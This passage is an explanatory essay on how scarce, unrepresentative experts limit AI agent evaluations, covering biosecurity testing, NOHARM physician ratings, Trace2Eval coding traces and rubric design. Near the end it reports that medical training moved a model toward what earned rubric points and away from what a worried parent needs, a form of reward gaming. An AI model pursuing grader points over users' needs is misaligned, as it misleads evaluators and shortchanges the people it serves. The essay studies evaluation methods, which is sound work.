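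In industrial work, the people who know a particular plant may soon leave. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) cites a second-hand estimate, from a 2021 industry report, that up to half of the experienced workforce at major oil and gas companies may retire within a decade. The paper proposes recording 60- to 90-minute interviews with these experts and letting colleagues question an AI system built from the recordings, but it reports no results. If the estimate is even roughly right, developers will have less time to consult experts in this field than in law, where new practitioners with similar training keep arriving. Instruments can help evaluate agents by showing whether a pump is running efficiently, but they can't show whether an agent would have handled an explosion that never happened.

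A shortage of experts is hardest to work around in biology safety testing. To find out whether a model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, testers need specialists who can recognise a workable answer, because nobody should test the answer by following it. Publishing the questions and rubrics could also help people who want to cause harm. Suppose 30 people are qualified and each can spare 20 hours a year. If a task takes 28 hours to write and review, as in ResearchRubrics, they can finish about 21 tasks a year, however much they are paid.

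### Money, access and records of real work

Outside such narrow fields, the limit may be money or access rather than people. A small group of experts can do a lot when a project uses their time well. For NOHARM, language models proposed 17,278 possible actions, which physicians and models condensed to 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action. The 29 physicians on the panel made about 440 ratings each, or about seven hours' work at a minute per rating. Researchers could then use those ratings to score 49 AI systems. Access to real cases was harder to get. Wu and colleagues worked from 4,356 consultations at one hospital system, Stanford's, and warn that privacy and governance rules limit what AI companies can see.

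If access is the main problem, hospitals and law firms may be in a better position than a richer AI company, because they already have the experts and the files.

Records of real work could also replace some interviews. The most developed example comes from coding. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) started with 20,000 anonymised recordings of people using coding agents in June and July 2026 and kept 129 requests that reflected the mix of work people wanted done. For each request, AI agents reconstructed the user's files and software as they had been before the session. The agents checked each reconstruction by repeating the original agent's actions and comparing the results, with an average match score of 0.92 out of 1. People then checked the reconstructions too, though some tasks still lacked important files.

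Experts did not have to invent tasks, but they still decided what counted as good work. They approved 11 aspects of quality and weighted accuracy at 50%, code quality at 35% and user experience at 15%. Other people scored sample work so that the researchers could calibrate the model grader. The finished grader agreed 93.0% of the time with people's judgements about whether work was usable, compared with 92.9% for human graders.

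Shi and colleagues also gave rubric-based feedback to 19 combinations of model and agent software, and the combinations' scores rose by an average of 10 points. The same rubric produced both the feedback and the new scores, so the increase doesn't prove that users would have been happier. Some repairs were plainly real, such as adding a missing interface so that users could operate it.

Coding suits this method unusually well, because a recording contains nearly everything the agent saw and did, and a computer can repeat the work. A record of a tax adviser's work might contain the final return but not the phone call in which the client mentioned a second home. Comments on drafts may preserve more of the reasoning. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) derives rubrics from experts' margin comments on other people's work. With a learned rubric, one model's score for predicting such comments rose from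 2.16 to 3.69. Law firms and newspapers already produce such comments every day, so they require no extra expert time, although clients might object to their use.

A developer may need few or no experts where a program can check the outcome, such as whether an account balances or software runs. But such checks usually cover only part of a job. Anna's tax return could have no arithmetic errors even in a year when she had just lost a $250,000 exclusion.

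### Whose standards

When only a handful of experts represent a profession, every agent can end up with their habits. Suppose 60% of a profession favours one treatment and 40% another. Most members of a randomly chosen panel of three would favour the less popular treatment about 35% of the time, compared with about 14% for a panel of 29.

A larger panel helps only if it represents the profession. Most of the NOHARM specialists worked in academic hospitals, and a hundred more from similar hospitals would probably share their assumptions about which tests are available. The researchers tried to limit this by assigning reviewers from different institutions, who made changes in 61% of cases, partly so that the recommendations would apply beyond one hospital.

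Rules for combining opinions also affect the standard. NOHARM counted an error as severe only if all three raters called it severe, and otherwise assigned it a lower level. This prevents one unusually alarmed physician from setting the rating, but it also means a lenient rater can lower it against the judgment of two colleagues.

Published guidelines are a broader source of criteria than individual opinion. *GAPS* generates its medical rubrics from guidelines and grades the evidence behind them, so anyone can trace a criterion to its source. But guideline committees are also small groups of experts, and their advice may barely cover a patient with three illnesses at once.

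Even when experts all agree, their views can differ from those of the people they serve. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, crowd workers' judgments of a reply were often closer than experts' to how the people seeking support had felt about it. The NOHARM raters were told to consider only medical harm and ignore cost. That was a sensible way to get consistent ratings, but a patient who has to pay for a scan may reasonably want an agent to consider its price.

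### Quality of work and alignment

Most of this evidence measures the quality of an agent's work, and only part of it bears on whether the agent pursues what its users and the public want. A model may overlook a deadline only because it lacks knowledge, and a more capable model with the same aims may not make that mistake.

The medical training results bear more directly on alignment because the untrained model did better on the same general criteria, so ignorance of medicine can't explain the decline. Training had moved the model away from what a worried parent needs and towards what earned points. The tutoring result is similar, since educators had been happy with the original responses. Neither study shows that a model knew its answers were worse or deliberately pursued a different goal.

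There is much less evidence about the public's interests. A powerful antibiotic might be the safest choice for one patient, but heavy use of such drugs makes them less effective for everybody. The NOHARM ratings leave out effects on the health system, so they can't show whether a model balances these interests reasonably. Infectious disease specialists can estimate both risks, but hiring more of them wouldn't settle how much risk one patient should accept for the sake of others, because that isn't a purely medical question.

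In biology, an answer can be harmful because it is correct. For example, a correct, complete and clearly written answer to a question about making a pathogen more dangerous would score well on an ordinary science rubric. Testers need an expert to tell them that the answer would work, and therefore that the model should have refused.
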